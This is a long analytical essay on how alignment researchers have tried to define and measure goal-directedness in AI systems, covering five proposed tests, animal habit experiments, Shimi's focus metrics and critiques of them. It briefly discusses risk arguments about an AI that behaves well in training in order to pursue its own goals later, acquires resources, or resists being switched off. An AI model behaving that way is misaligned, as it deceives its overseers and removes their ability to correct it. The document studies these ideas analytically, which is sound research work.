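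Alignment researchers had argued for this mostly by reasoning about hypothetical systems, but psychologists had been running experiments on it for more than 50 years. The review relied on Dolan and Dayan's 2013 survey of that work, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*. In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists believed that a rat in a maze learns links between stimuli and responses. Edward Tolman thought that the rat learns a map. Rats that had explored a maze without any reward later learned the way to a reward faster than rats that were new to it, which supported Tolman's view. In another experiment, thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for water and some for a salt solution. When experimenters later deprived them of salt, the second group pressed more than the first, although the lever now delivered nothing. These rats had learned that the lever produced salt before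 they needed any.

Later researchers turned this contrast into a definition with two criteria. An action is goal-directed if it reflects the animal's knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that outcome when it acts. A habit is behavior that past rewards have ingrained, whatever the outcome is worth now.

To test whether an action depends on the current value of its outcome, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, makes that food unpalatable, and then gives the rat the lever again without delivering any food. A rat that was pressing to get the food will press less, while one that presses out of habit will carry on. The experimenter withholds the food because a rat that got bad food after every press could learn to stop from that new experience. To test whether the rat knows what the action leads to, the experimenter makes the food equally available whether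 or not the rat presses. A goal-directed rat will again press less.

These are full operational tests, because their steps are stated and "habit" is a possible result. Experiments on people have also produced both results, goal-directed and habitual. Valentin and colleagues taught volunteers two actions that earned two different foods, then fed them one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. The volunteers then performed the action that had earned that food less often. Tricomi and colleagues gave some people a little training and others a great deal. After the same kind of devaluation, only the group with little training responded to the change.

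Evidence from rats also suggests that the answers reflect a real difference in the brain. Damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, keeps behavior goal-directed even after long training, while damage to a neighboring part makes habits appear early.

But the psychologists' term is narrower than loose goal-directedness. Dolan and Dayan associate goal-directed control with planning, in which the animal uses a learned model of its environment to work through a tree of possible actions and outcomes. They associate habit with learning that needs no such model. The experimenters use behavior as evidence about which mechanism is in control, and Hubinger wanted to know something similar about networks.

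The review adopted the contrast between flexible and inflexible behavior but not the procedures. Its test doesn't specify what to change or which response to measure. That looks like a missed opportunity, though adapting the procedures to AI would take some work. With Barnett's nearest-key network, a tester could arrange for the agent to receive the same number of keys whether or not it walked to them. A network that followed Barnett's rule would keep walking towards any key in sight, so the test would classify its behavior as habit. But a rat learns during the session that pressing makes no difference, and a network whose training has ended may be unable to do the same.

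Devaluation is harder still, because the tester must first decide which outcome to devalue. In a maze with more keys than chests, the surplus keys are worthless to an agent that wants open chests, and by that standard the network's key-gathering is a habit, but the same keys keep their full value for an agent that wants keys. The animal experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter knows what the rat was working for. Similar ideas have since returned to the AI literature. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervention-based tests to separate systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one.

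### Looking far ahead

Under the fourth test, the more goal-directed a system is, the longer the time span of its goals should be. The review acknowledges that this intuition is almost entirely specific to AI alignment. Neither Dennett nor the psychologists require it, and a rat that presses a lever for a pellet due in one second can count as goal-directed.

Alignment writing often associates goal-directedness with long horizons. Shah's examples of AI that isn't goal-directed included act-based agents, which consider only their supervisor's short-term preferences. Eric Drexler had proposed building a collection of specialized AI services instead of a single general agent. He distinguished these services from goal-directed systems partly because they would have only enough resources to consider the near future.

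"Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" suggests that the intuition that goal-directed systems are far-sighted may come from the dangers that concern the field. One danger is that a machine will acquire abilities and resources because these help with almost any goal. Another is that it will behave well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Neither makes sense for a machine whose goals extend only to the next moment. The review also mentions Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes for it, and suggests that this becomes an existential problem only over long periods and under enormous optimization pressure.

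Long horizons are also part of what Shah called the Misspecified Goal argument, which he had set out to clarify in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. The argument starts from very intelligent systems that can make long-term plans, and concludes that they will work against us if their goals are even slightly wrong.

The fourth test describes the goals that would be dangerous, so someone who only wants to know what a goal is has little reason to accept it. It implies that a forester who plants oaks for her grandchildren is more goal-directed than a sprinter in an Olympic final, which few people would say.

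### Ability and efficiency

The fifth test allows for agents that are bad at achieving their goals by splitting competence into two parts. The first, called *ideal accomplishment* in the review, is how far a system can get in achieving its goal across many contexts. The second, *efficiency*, is how fast it gets there. For a chess player, ideal accomplishment might be the range of opponents the player can beat, and efficiency might be how few moves the player needs. A definition passes if it requires no more than a minimum of ideal accomplishment and if efficiency rises with goal-directedness.

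Suppose two agents start on square 14 and always finish on square 10. One gets there in four moves, and the other wanders for forty. Although both reach the same square, the direct one should count as more goal-directed under a definition that passes the test. A third agent also wants to reach square 10 but never gets past square 13. An observer who saw only its behavior could not tell what it wanted, so behavioral definitions need some minimum level of ability. Definitions based on a system's internals don't need one, because the goal can be found there even if the behavior never reveals it.

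Beyond that minimum, Dennett's view doesn't require success. He would attribute the difference between a good chess player and a bad one to their beliefs about the game, and ascribe the same desire to win to both. Some experiments support requiring so little. Zhi-Xuan's program modeled the agents it observed as limited planners and still identified their goals in some cases, though from a small set fixed in advance. Jonnavittula and Losey tried to infer what people want from imperfect demonstrations. Their method assumed that the demonstrator could have done only things very close to what they actually did, which kept it from treating mistakes as preferences.

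The link between goal-directedness and efficiency is less secure. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, had proposed the *quantilizer*, a design that ranks its possible actions by a utility function and then picks at random from the top few percent instead of taking the best. Given a hundred equally likely plans for making paper clips and a cutoff of 10%, it would choose one of the ten best plans, each with equal probability. The hope is that it would run a successful paper clip factory without trying to turn the rest of the world into paper clips. A quantilizer is less efficient than a maximizer by design, yet it still picks plans for how well they serve a goal, so it seems odd to call it much less goal-directed. The review presents this as a possible argument that efficiency is part of what makes goal-directedness dangerous, not part of goal-directedness itself, but keeps efficiency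 in the test.

### How four definitions scored

The authors then applied the tests to four proposals. One was Dennett's intentional stance. Another was the version of it that they found in Fernandez's post, on which a system is goal-directed if it is most efficiently described as maximizing a utility function. Kosoy had offered a formula that scores a policy by how complex any equally successful policy would have to be. Ngo, finally, had listed six traits in *AGI safety from first principles*:

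- *Self-awareness:* the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world.
- *Planning:* it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism:* it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale:* its choices respond to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- *Coherence:* all its parts work towards the one plan it judges best.
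- *Flexibility:* it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Ngo treated each trait as a matter of degree. He noted that people are far from fully consequentialist, since they often follow moral rules regardless of the outcome.

| Test | Intentional stance | Utility-maximizing version | Ngo's six criteria | Kosoy's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Weak: no account of what a goal is | Passes, if the explanation is simpler than a mechanical one | Concrete, but hard to evaluate | Goals are utility functions paired with starting beliefs; no clear verdict |
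| Explanation | Strong | No separate verdict | Satisfying | Clear for a perfect score, doubtful below it |
| Generalization | Good | No separate verdict | Good, assuming competence | Good, once the goal is fixed |
| Far-sightedness | Not addressed | No separate verdict | Explicitly required | Not addressed |
| Competence | Good | No separate verdict | Good | Good: efficiency rises with the score |

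The utility-maximizing version has so many blanks because the review covers only what it adds to Dennett, a definite idea of a goal. Shah's newsletter filled in the blanks and rated this version well on all five tests.

Ngo's list did well, as one might expect, since it includes scale and flexibility by name. The reviewers' only criticism was that it deals with how goal-directedness arises and is less helpful for predicting what a goal-directed system will do. They left self-awareness out of their own tests because Ngo's list was the only thing they had read that made it a condition.

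The reviewers were harder on the intentional stance. It did decently on the tests, but they admitted that this might be because Dennett's book was such a large part of the literature from which they had drawn them. It also lacks formalization. They asked whether "better explained" refers to accuracy, the amount of computation, or both; how many errors an explanation may make before it fails; and what form the explanation should take. Critics found the same gaps in the looser idea as a whole.

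The review says the gaps matter because people so readily see minds in things. Its example is ELIZA, an early computer program that played a psychologist by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Users quickly became attached to it even though its rule was very simple, which surprised its programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum. Some evidence points the other way. When Marchesi and colleagues showed people a humanoid robot's actions, the participants slightly preferred explanations from the design stance. The review suggests that people may be less easily misled when they judge a machine's actions than when they converse with it.

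Turning the stance into utility maximization specifies the form of the explanation but not how to measure its simplicity. Even so, the review considered this one of the two most promising proposals, partly because Laurent Orseau and colleagues had already used a similar comparison to identify goal-directed behavior in toy environments. The other was Kosoy's formula, which was fully formal but so compressed that the review found it hard to judge.

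### Whether the tests are crisp

None of the five is an operational test of a system, and the 2021 review did not present them as such. Nobody could apply them to the nearest-key network and get a verdict. The review came close to using them this way once, when it compared goal-directedness with Alex Flint's broad notion of optimization. Flint called something an *optimizing system* if it robustly pushes the world into a small set of target states, and his examples included a growing tree and a computer finding the square root of 2 by gradient descent. The review judged that such systems hardly satisfy all the tests, but did not say which tests a tree fails, or by how much.

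The tests were meant to refute definitions, so it is fairer to ask whether they can. Most of them require some quantity to rise with goal-directedness: the advantage of goal-based predictions, generalization, time span, or efficiency. None of these quantities comes with a unit or a threshold, but the tests can still rule out some definitions. For example, a definition fails the third test if it rates Shah's tic-tac-toe lookup table as more goal-directed than the searching program, because the program copes with reversed rules and the table doesn't.

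This works because everyone agrees about which of the two programs generalizes better. In harder cases people won't agree, and the test calls for "a suitable definition of generalization" without supplying one. Someone whose preferred definition of goal-directedness is failing the test can always look for another notion of generalization under which it passes.

The tests can also conflict. Suppose an explorer can find its way through any maze but looks only a few steps ahead, while a planner plans a year ahead but can navigate only the one maze it knows. Under a strict reading, the third test doesn't let a definition rate the planner higher, and the fourth doesn't let it rate the explorer higher. A definition that gives every system a number would have to give these two the same one. A definition that only ranks systems could leave them unranked, which the authors had allowed for by saying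 that some levels of goal-directedness may not be comparable. Under a loose reading, each test describes a tendency, so no single pair of systems can show that a definition fails it.

"Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" applies its five tests loosely. It finds the intentional stance's account of goals disappointing, and the stance doesn't address the long term, but the review still rates it as decent overall. Kosoy's formula doesn't address the long term either, yet it is recommended. The review rejects no proposal for failing a test. The tests are a good checklist for comparing definitions point by point and noticing what each leaves out, but two people using it could give the same definition different marks.

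One commenter suggested that a definition of goal-directedness needs little precision if it is just a useful category for predicting certain systems, but more if it must not depend on human observers. Shimi agreed that practical use leaves less room for philosophical nitpicking, but he thought it still requires a fairly concrete definition and that the field was far from having one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) later argued that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

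### Intuitions first, or the risk argument first

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given feedback on a draft of the review, was not persuaded by its method. He saw little point in finding out what people seem to mean by goal-directedness, and preferred to look for a definition that makes sense of the standard arguments about AI risk. If there is no such definition, he wrote, "great!", because then those arguments are wrong.

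Shah took a similar view. He thought the five properties described pretty well what people mean when they call a system goal-directed, but he was less sure that all five matter to the case for AI risk. He singled out explainability as one that didn't seem to matter. He accepted that looking for definitions with all five properties might be a useful research strategy, but he would choose the definition that makes the risk argument work best.

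Shimi replied to Kokotajlo that the aim was the same, but it looked extremely hard to prove that no property could make the arguments work. People who invoke goal-directedness seem to have a cluster of similar concepts in mind. He proposed formalizing this cluster first, then checking whether the arguments hold. If they failed, he would count that as strong evidence against them in general. He called this a bet that the arguments behave the same way under the intuitive concept as under any other.

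Kokotajlo thought that trying hard to find a suitable concept was a better way to show that none exists. If the arguments failed under the concept Shimi built from other people's intuitions, Kokotajlo would not be fully satisfied until someone had tried to repair them with a different concept. This seems right. An argument may fail because its conclusion is false or because someone chose an unhelpful definition, and it is hard to distinguish these cases using Shimi's procedure.

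Shimi answered at greater length in a separate post, *Against the Backward Approach to Goal-Directedness*. He called his own method the forward approach because it goes from intuitions to a definition and then to the arguments. The backward approach starts from the arguments and asks what property they need. He said he had once planned to pursue both and have them meet in the middle, but lost faith in the backward approach when he tried it on Stephen Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*.

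Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, such as improving themselves and becoming more rational. Shimi asked what Omohundro had to assume about the systems to reach these conclusions. The argument for self-improvement depends on the assumption that a goal-directed system will do things that clearly make it better at reaching its goal, and the argument for rationality depends on much the same assumption. But this is the property Shimi was trying to formalize, so the backward approach returned him to the starting point of the forward approach.

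The review's fourth test, about time span, is a counterexample. It has almost no support outside alignment, and the review traces it to arguments about risk. These arguments can therefore add a definite requirement that ordinary intuitions about goals do not.

Arguments about how AI will behave might also supply the thresholds that the five tests lack. For example, the argument that an AI will resist being switched off requires a system that looks far enough ahead to see that it can't achieve its goal once it is off, and that is flexible enough to act on this the first time the situation arises. A tester could try to find out whether a system meets that standard. The standard is specific to this one argument, and it leaves open whether anyone will build a system that meets it.

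Kokotajlo responded to the post that testing definitions against intuitions might rule out some that work perfectly well for the risk arguments. He wanted intuitions to guide the search, not to be a test that a definition must pass. Shimi said that he and Kokotajlo seemed to agree. Shimi did not fully share all the intuitions in the review, and thought a definition could contradict some of them and still be fine if it worked for the arguments. That position is sensible, but it greatly weakens the idea that failing a test falsifies a definition.

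Ngo denied that the two approaches were really distinct. He argued that if the forward approach relies only on intuitions about human goals, it will probably miss important ideas, and if it relies on intuitions about extreme cases such as superintelligent machines, it is not so different from starting with the risks. He also thought it was a mistake to expect a formal or fundamental definition of agency, just as it would be for tables or democracy. He recommended treating such concepts as loose clusters of traits, and asking which traits are most useful to include and how they interact. Shimi conceded that his distinction had come to feel "shakier by the day", but he still believed that there was a core concept, close to human goal-directedness, which researchers should find first and then adapt to alignment.

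The two also disagreed about what a definition should predict. Ngo distinguished two kinds of definition. One helps predict how an agent not yet observed will behave, based on how it was trained. The other helps predict what an existing system will do next, based on what it has done so far. He thought the first kind was more important because highly capable general AI did not yet exist to be observed, behavior can deceive, and anyone who builds a system with dangerous goals will need to know why the goals arose in order to change the training. Shimi accepted this last point but thought researchers needed a definition they could check concretely in a system before studying how training produces goal-directedness. Ngo answered that researchers have to do both together, using examples and counterexamples to correct a tentative definition as they go.

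Ngo's plan was to identify the kinds of thinking that would make an AI dangerous, find the traits that add a lot to the danger but little to the usefulness, and design training that prevents those traits. Shimi thought researchers did not yet understand the traits well enough to design the training. He kept looking for the core concept, which he and Kosoy had both already tried to express as a quantity.

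## Two early attempts at a number, and why they fell short

Shimi made his first attempt in *Focus* in June 2020, seven months before the literature review. He accepted Dennett's intentional stance but disagreed with people who use it to predict that a system will achieve its goal. AlphaGo usually wins, so it seems natural to say it aims to win. It would lose consistently to AlphaZero, a stronger program, but a change of opponent is no reason to say AlphaGo has stopped trying.

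A weak human player usually loses too, but can be as intent on winning as a champion. Shimi wanted to measure how much a system is trying to accomplish a goal, which he called its *focus*, separately from how well it does. He accepted that focus might require some ability, since very bad play makes it debatable whether the player is trying to win. A commenter gave the example of AlphaZero at the start of its training, when someone watching it play chess might ask what it was trying to do.

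### Distance from a trained policy

Shimi's procedure takes a system and a goal, which he defined as a set of states:

1. Turn the goal into a reward of 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning can produce for this reward, including half-trained ones.
3. Choose a way to measure the distance between two policies. If they always take the same action in the same state, one can count the states in which they act differently, which is called the Hamming distance. If they act with certain probabilities, one can use a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions.
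4. Measure the distance from the system to the set of trained policies. The smaller the distance, the higher the focus.

On a row of 20 squares with square 10 as the goal, a fully trained policy moves towards square 10 from each of the other 19. Suppose a system does the same, except that it goes the wrong way on squares 17, 18 and 19. A learner that has practiced only near the goal might make the same three mistakes, and its half-trained policy is also in the set. If it does, the system's distance from the set is 0 and its focus is as high as possible, even though it differs from the fully trained policy in three states. In the same way, the weak Go player can have high focus despite playing badly.

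### How much training is enough

The half-trained policies also cause the first problem, which Shimi pointed out himself. If training can start from any policy and stop immediately, every policy is in the set and every system has maximal focus on every goal. He suggested requiring enough training to update the learner's estimate for every state at least once.

Joe Collman, who later co-wrote the literature review, thought this condition would be either too strict or too loose. A learner that has visited every possible position in Go will be extremely good at it, so the condition would exclude the weak players whom Shimi wanted to include. If indirect updates count, a single adjustment to a neural network can change its estimates for a huge number of positions, so the learner might meet the condition after almost no training. Shimi replied that he was no longer convinced by the condition and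 had no decent alternative.

Requiring a minimum amount of training would not be enough if every training method is allowed. Shah pointed out that someone could write a method that outputs one particular policy when the goal is G and does ordinary reinforcement learning otherwise, so any policy could get into the set for G. This is the triviality problem again, with the arbitrary behavior stored in the training method instead of the utility function. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the most interesting question was which policies training tends to settle into and what they have in common. Shimi agreed that the difficulty was finding a definition of these policies that is neither trivial nor too restrictive.

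### Knowing too little or too much

Shimi had hoped to limit the set to the policies produced by one method, such as SARSA. Basic, tabular SARSA stores an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. When the learner visits a state, it updates only that state's estimates, so learning which way to turn in one corridor teaches it nothing about an identical corridor elsewhere. Shah considered generalization a key feature of goal-directedness, so he objected to a standard based on policies that don't generalize at all. Other methods estimate rewards with a formula or a neural network and can generalize, but he thought their policies were typically terrible at it.

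Training on every state would make generalization unnecessary, but the trained policies would then reflect information that the agent being judged may lack. Shah imagined wanting to eat sweet things and trying an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be very bitter. A policy trained on every state would avoid the fruit because its training had already covered the bitter taste. Shah's decision to try it, though sensible, would therefore count as evidence that he wasn't after sweet things.

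Shimi called the example spot on, but said that focus could still be high if such mistakes were rare. For instance, if five foods out of a hundred are unfamiliar and bitter, someone who tries them all differs from the fully trained policy in only five states. This reply works in familiar surroundings but is much weaker in the new ones that matter most for a test, because an agent may have to experiment most of the time there.

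### Goals that are too easy

A system can have maximal focus on several goals at once, because focus, unlike probability, does not have to be divided among them. If the goal consists of all possible states, every policy is optimal, so every system has maximal focus on it. Collman found this strange, and preferred to say that a system's behavior is *consistent with* a certain focus. He also objected to goals of the form "A or B". He did not want to call a system that fetches him bananas maximally focused on "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess".

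Collman suggested that a goal should specify a set of states for each of many environments, and that a system's focus should depend on the environment where it does worst. One environment could contain no bananas but include a chessboard on which the system can give checkmate in one move. A system that cares only about bananas would ignore the board, so it would get a low score for the goal "bananas or chess".

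Shimi liked the idea but did not see how it solved the problem, because he thought focus on a larger goal is always at least as high as focus on a smaller goal inside it. He gave no proof. The claim is plausible when the system can reach both goals, since a half-trained policy that knows only the way to the bananas could come from training on either goal. But it fails when the smaller goal is out of reach. In a room without bananas, no policy earns the banana reward, so all policies are equally good at "fetch bananas" and the system's focus on it is maximal. Its focus on "bananas or chess" is lower, because it could have won at chess and didn't. Collman's suggestion therefore seems to work better than Shimi thought.

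Shimi preferred to correct for easy goals by weighting each goal in inverse proportion to the number of states it contains. A goal of one state would get full weight, while the goal of all possible states would need a far higher focus to compensate for being trivial. But a goal's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. If every path in a maze leads to the same exit, "be at the exit" is a goal of one state, and a system can achieve it by wandering at random.

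### Two goals that differ in one state

Michele Campolo, the review's other co-author, described a chain of N states. From each state, one action leads to the next state and another leads back to the first state. One agent gets its reward in state k and a second agent in state k + 1.

Suppose that N is 100 and k is 40. To collect its reward as often as possible, the first agent advances to state 40, returns to state 1 and starts again. The second does the same but turns back at state 41. If either agent is further along the chain, it also returns to state 1, because there is no other way back to its reward. The two policies therefore differ only in state 40, where the first agent turns back and the second goes on. Their Hamming distance is 1, which is 1% of the states. As N grows, this percentage becomes negligible, and each agent seems almost perfectly focused on the other's goal.

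Campolo thought this might mean that the two goals are similar. Shimi replied that perhaps nobody could distinguish them by behavior. That seems too pessimistic, because anyone who watches a single circuit can tell the agents apart. The first agent never enters state 41, while the second enters it once every 41 steps. The Hamming distance hides this because it counts every state equally, including the 59 states beyond state 41 that neither agent enters in normal operation.

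The results are also lopsided. The second agent passes through state 40 on every circuit, so it achieves the first agent's goal once every 41 steps, close to the best possible rate of once every 40. The first agent never achieves the second agent's goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives another example of this problem with nearby goals: winning a match and winning it by a certain margin.

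Alex Flint doubted that any distance between policies would correspond reasonably well to similarity of behavior. He noted that flipping the sign of one crucial parameter in a neural network might turn purposeful behavior into chaos. Shimi replied that he was comparing what systems do, not their parameters or code. This deals with Flint's example but not with Campolo's, in which the distance compares behavior but gives too little weight to the one choice that matters.

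### Planners that can fail

In the comments on Shimi's post, Tan Zhi-Xuan pointed out that the post was similar in spirit to a project already under way. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted a machine that could work out what people are trying to do even when they fail, so that it could help them. They noted that 18-month-old infants can already do this.

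They modeled the agent as a planner that limits how much it searches before acting, rather than comparing it with trained policies. The planner looks for a route to its goal, mostly exploring states that look promising by some rule of thumb, such as how close they are to the goal. If it has not found a complete route after exploring a certain number of states, it follows a partial route to a promising state and plans again from there. Such a planner can fail because its rule of thumb is poor or because it stops searching too early. Zhi-Xuan described these as roughly a lack of competence and a lack of effort, which Shimi's half-trained policies do not separate.

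To infer a goal, the method starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. It simulates planners for every goal and gives more weight to those that match what the agent does. Suppose a blue gem, a red gem and a yellow gem are equally likely goals. The agent makes a move that 60% of the blue-gem planners would make, but only 30% of the red-gem planners and 10% of the yellow-gem planners. The probability that the goal is the blue gem rises from 33% to 60%. A second move with the same percentages raises it to 78%, because 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.78.

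Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this in a maze with locked doors, single-use keys, and three gems. In one run, the agent picked up a key and needed two more to reach the blue gem. It used the first key on a door that brought it closer to the gem, then got stuck. When the agent picked up that key, the method's results left all three gems as possible goals. The method ruled out the red gem when the agent walked past the door to it, and identified the blue gem as the goal when the agent unlocked the wrong door. Shimi wanted a measure of focus to be able to identify a goal that the agent never achieves, as the method did here.

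They also asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at regular points in ten runs, six of which involved failure or inefficient plans. The method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgments, compared with 0.51 for a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. That version treats imperfect behavior as random noise in single actions, so when an agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed, it continued to favor the wrong gem. The sample was small, and the researchers called this a pilot study.

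A larger comparison used four kinds of problem. The table shows how often each method's top guess was right after three quarters of a run:

| Problem | Possible goals | Bounded planner | Inverse reinforcement learning | Same, with advance access to the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi carrying a passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Blocks that spell words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
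| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Standard inverse reinforcement learning did best on the taxi problem, which has only 125 states. On the gem and server problems it did no better than guessing, because its calculations did not converge in such large environments. In the gem maze, it took an average of 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 seconds for the bounded planner. The last column is a useful benchmark but not a practical alternative, since an observer can't see a run before it happens.

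These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the imperfect runs came from the same kind of planner that the method assumes. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review reported a similar concern, that the method assumes actions have predictable effects and the observer knows the agent's planning strategy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had tested what happens when the assumed strategy is wrong. With runs by five human players, the top guess was right 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time with the blocks. But when the planners in the block problem used a much cruder rule of thumb than the method assumed, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%.

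The method also assumes that an agent has one of the listed goals. Its probabilities always add up to 100% across those goals, so it can't conclude that the agent has none. Given Barnett's nearest-key network, which isn't seeking any of the gems, it would still divide the probability among the blue, red and yellow ones. It might stay uncertain, but it would be just as uncertain early in a run by an agent strongly directed at the blue gem. The method is still good evidence that a formal model can separate an agent's goals from its ability.

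### Four numbers for each goal

In 2021 Shimi tried again, with four numbers that he called sufficient statistics for studying goal-directedness. He reused the word *focus* for the set of four. He assumed unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of how a system would behave from every starting state in a large but finite collection of environments. He wanted to establish what to look for, and left the problem of finding it in a real system for later.

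A goal now specifies the states to reach in each environment, as Collman had suggested. The goal g must also be simpler than the system's policy π, meaning K(g) < K(π), where K is *description complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. This excludes goals that merely repeat the behavior. A program for the goal "end up wherever this system ends up" would have to simulate the system, so it would be longer than a program for the system itself.

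The protection is weaker for complicated systems. Suppose the shortest program for a large network takes a billion bits, and the network ends up in one state in each of a thousand environments. If naming each state takes 20 bits, a list of all thousand takes about 20,000 bits. That is far below the limit, so the list counts as a possible goal even though it only records what happened.

The first number, *complexity*, is 1 − 1/K(g). A goal that takes 10 bits to describe scores 0.9, and one that takes 1,000 bits scores 0.999. Shimi wanted it mainly for choosing between goals that fit about equally well, because he thought it would help judge which was more likely to emerge from training.

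The second number, *generalization*, measures how often the system reaches the goal:

generalization = average over environments of (share of starting states from which π reaches the goal − triviality)

Only starting states from which the goal is reachable count, and a negative average becomes 0. *Triviality* is 1 divided by the number of steps that a policy of random moves needs to reach a certain probability of being in a goal state. If the system succeeds from nine starting states out of ten, and random moves take 20 steps to reach that probability, the score for that environment is 0.9 − 1/20 = 0.85. This is a better correction than the size of the goal, because it would also lower the score for the exit that every path leads to. But Shimi didn't know how to choose the required probability.

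*Efficiency* looks only at the successful runs:

efficiency = average of (steps the best policy needs ÷ steps π takes)

An agent that takes the shortest route, four steps, scores 1, and one that takes forty steps to reach the same square scores 0.1. The *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* divides competence into two parts, which correspond to generalization and efficiency.

*Explainability* is the most complicated of the four. It compares the system with a policy μ trained to reach the goal. For each state s and action a, the *action value* q(s, a) is the total reward that μ can expect after taking that action. At each step, one takes the value of the best action, subtracts the value of the action the system chose, and divides by the value of the best action:

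deviation = (highest q − q of the chosen action) ÷ highest q

One then averages this over all steps, starting states and environments, using the trained policy μ that best explains the system. A perfect match gives a deviation of 0, so one has to subtract the deviation from 1 to get a score that is high when the goal explains the behavior well, as Shimi intended.

The policy μ doesn't have to be optimal, but it has to do at least n times as well as random moves. This replaces the 2020 requirement of a minimum amount of training with a minimum level of performance. Shimi recognized that n was important but did not know how to choose it. If random moves reach the goal 30% of the time, setting n at 3 requires a policy that succeeds at least 90% of the time, and setting it at 4 rules out every policy.

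### Adding a mechanical rival

These four numbers measure how well a goal fits, but not whether a simple mechanical model would fit better. Shimi therefore added a score for the system as a whole, which is the highest share of its actions that any short program can predict. Subtracting this score from a goal's explainability gives a number between −1 and 1. A result near 1 means the goal is the better explanation, and a result near −1 means the mechanical model is.

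The two scores give credit differently. A goal gets partial credit when the system chooses an action almost as good as the best one, but a mechanical model gets none unless it predicts the exact action. If the actions are directions in steps of 5 degrees, a prediction off by 5 degrees scores the same as one in the opposite direction. Shimi noticed this and suggested adjusting the score when some actions resemble each other.

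He also required the mechanical program to be much shorter than the shortest program for the system itself. This makes sense for a large network, where an equally long program would hardly be a simple explanation. But for a simple system, the requirement excludes the obvious explanation. The shortest program for the nearest-key network is more or less Barnett's rule about walls and visible keys, so the mechanical program would have to be much shorter than that rule. The comparison could then favor the goal "be at a key" only because the requirement had excluded the best mechanical explanation.

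A commenter asked whether the scores for all possible goals should be combined, since each set covers only one goal. Shimi regarded a system's goal-directedness as the whole collection of scores, one set for each goal, rather than a single total. To identify a system's main goal, he tentatively suggested checking whether one goal has about twice the generalization of the next best. If none does, the system would have no clearly representative goal. The commenter also asked whether lower numbers were supposed to mean a safer system. Shimi replied that a system with one such dominant goal seemed more at risk of the problems Shah had linked to goal-directedness.

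### An arbitrary formula

Wentworth objected first to the term "sufficient statistics". A sufficient statistic captures everything in the data relevant to a given question. For example, the mean and variance of a sample from a bell curve contain all the sample's information about future draws. To justify the term, Shimi would have had to show that nothing about a system's behavior beyond the proposed statistics could matter to its goal-directedness, and Wentworth saw no attempt to show this.

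He then asked why the formulas took the form they did. Explainability uses maximums and averages, but Shimi had given no reason to prefer these to, say, logarithms or weighted averages. One could also add 3 to the denominator. If the best action is worth 10 and the system chooses one worth 8, the original formula gives a deviation of (10 − 8) / 10 = 0.2, while this variant gives 2/13, or about 0.15. The idea of explaining behavior by a goal gives no reason to prefer either formula.

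Wentworth also had a stronger argument against the formula. Adding the same amount to every action value doesn't change which actions are better, so the new values represent the same goal. But adding 90 to both values in the example changes the deviation from 0.2 to (100 − 98) / 100 = 0.02, so the goal now seems to explain the same behavior ten times better. Multiplying the values doesn't cause this problem. Doubling both, for example, gives (20 − 16) / 20, which is still 0.2.

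The problem arises with Shimi's own reward, which subtracts 1 for each step until the system reaches the goal, so the action values are usually negative. If the best action is worth −5 and the chosen one −6, the deviation is 1 / −5 = −0.2, which is outside the range from 0 to 1 that he wanted. Adding 10 to both values changes the deviation to 0.2, and adding 100 changes it to about 0.01. Someone has to choose the amount to add, and that choice largely determines the result.

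Dividing by the gap between the values of the best and worst actions fixes this particular fault. If the worst action is worth 0, the deviation is (10 − 8) / (10 − 0) = 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 when we add 90 to all three values. But suppose the agent could also jump off a cliff, an action worth −90. It still chooses the action worth 8, but its deviation falls to 2/100 = 0.02 just because a terrible option exists. The fix replaces one arbitrary choice with another, which supports Wentworth's broader point. He argued that if several formulas seem equally reasonable but give different answers, researchers haven't understood the concept well enough to quantify it and have only a *proxy*.

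Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law. If a company earned approval for systems with high explainability, it could raise the measured explainability just by adding a large constant to the action values. Wentworth's *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, which grew out of his discussion with Shimi, makes this point with an invented story about secret messages. Engineers want what an enemy can see to contain no information about a message, so they require the two to have zero correlation, but the enemy still reads the messages.

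A simple example reproduces the engineers' mistake. If the enemy sees −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the secret is the square of that number, the correlation is zero but the enemy can work out the secret every time. In the story, Claude Shannon suggests using mutual information instead, which is the number of bits that knowing one thing saves when communicating another. This description leads to essentially one formula. Zero correlation is the wrong condition, one of many that seem to express "no information".

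### What Shimi conceded

Shimi first replied that he knew what a sufficient statistic was and agreed that he hadn't shown his numbers to be sufficient. He still thought it productive to propose them as if they were, so that people could ask whether generalization, efficiency and explainability are enough to study a given question about goals, and whether his formulas express these properties adequately. Wentworth answered that the three properties might sometimes be enough, but that the formulas definitely didn't express them adequately.

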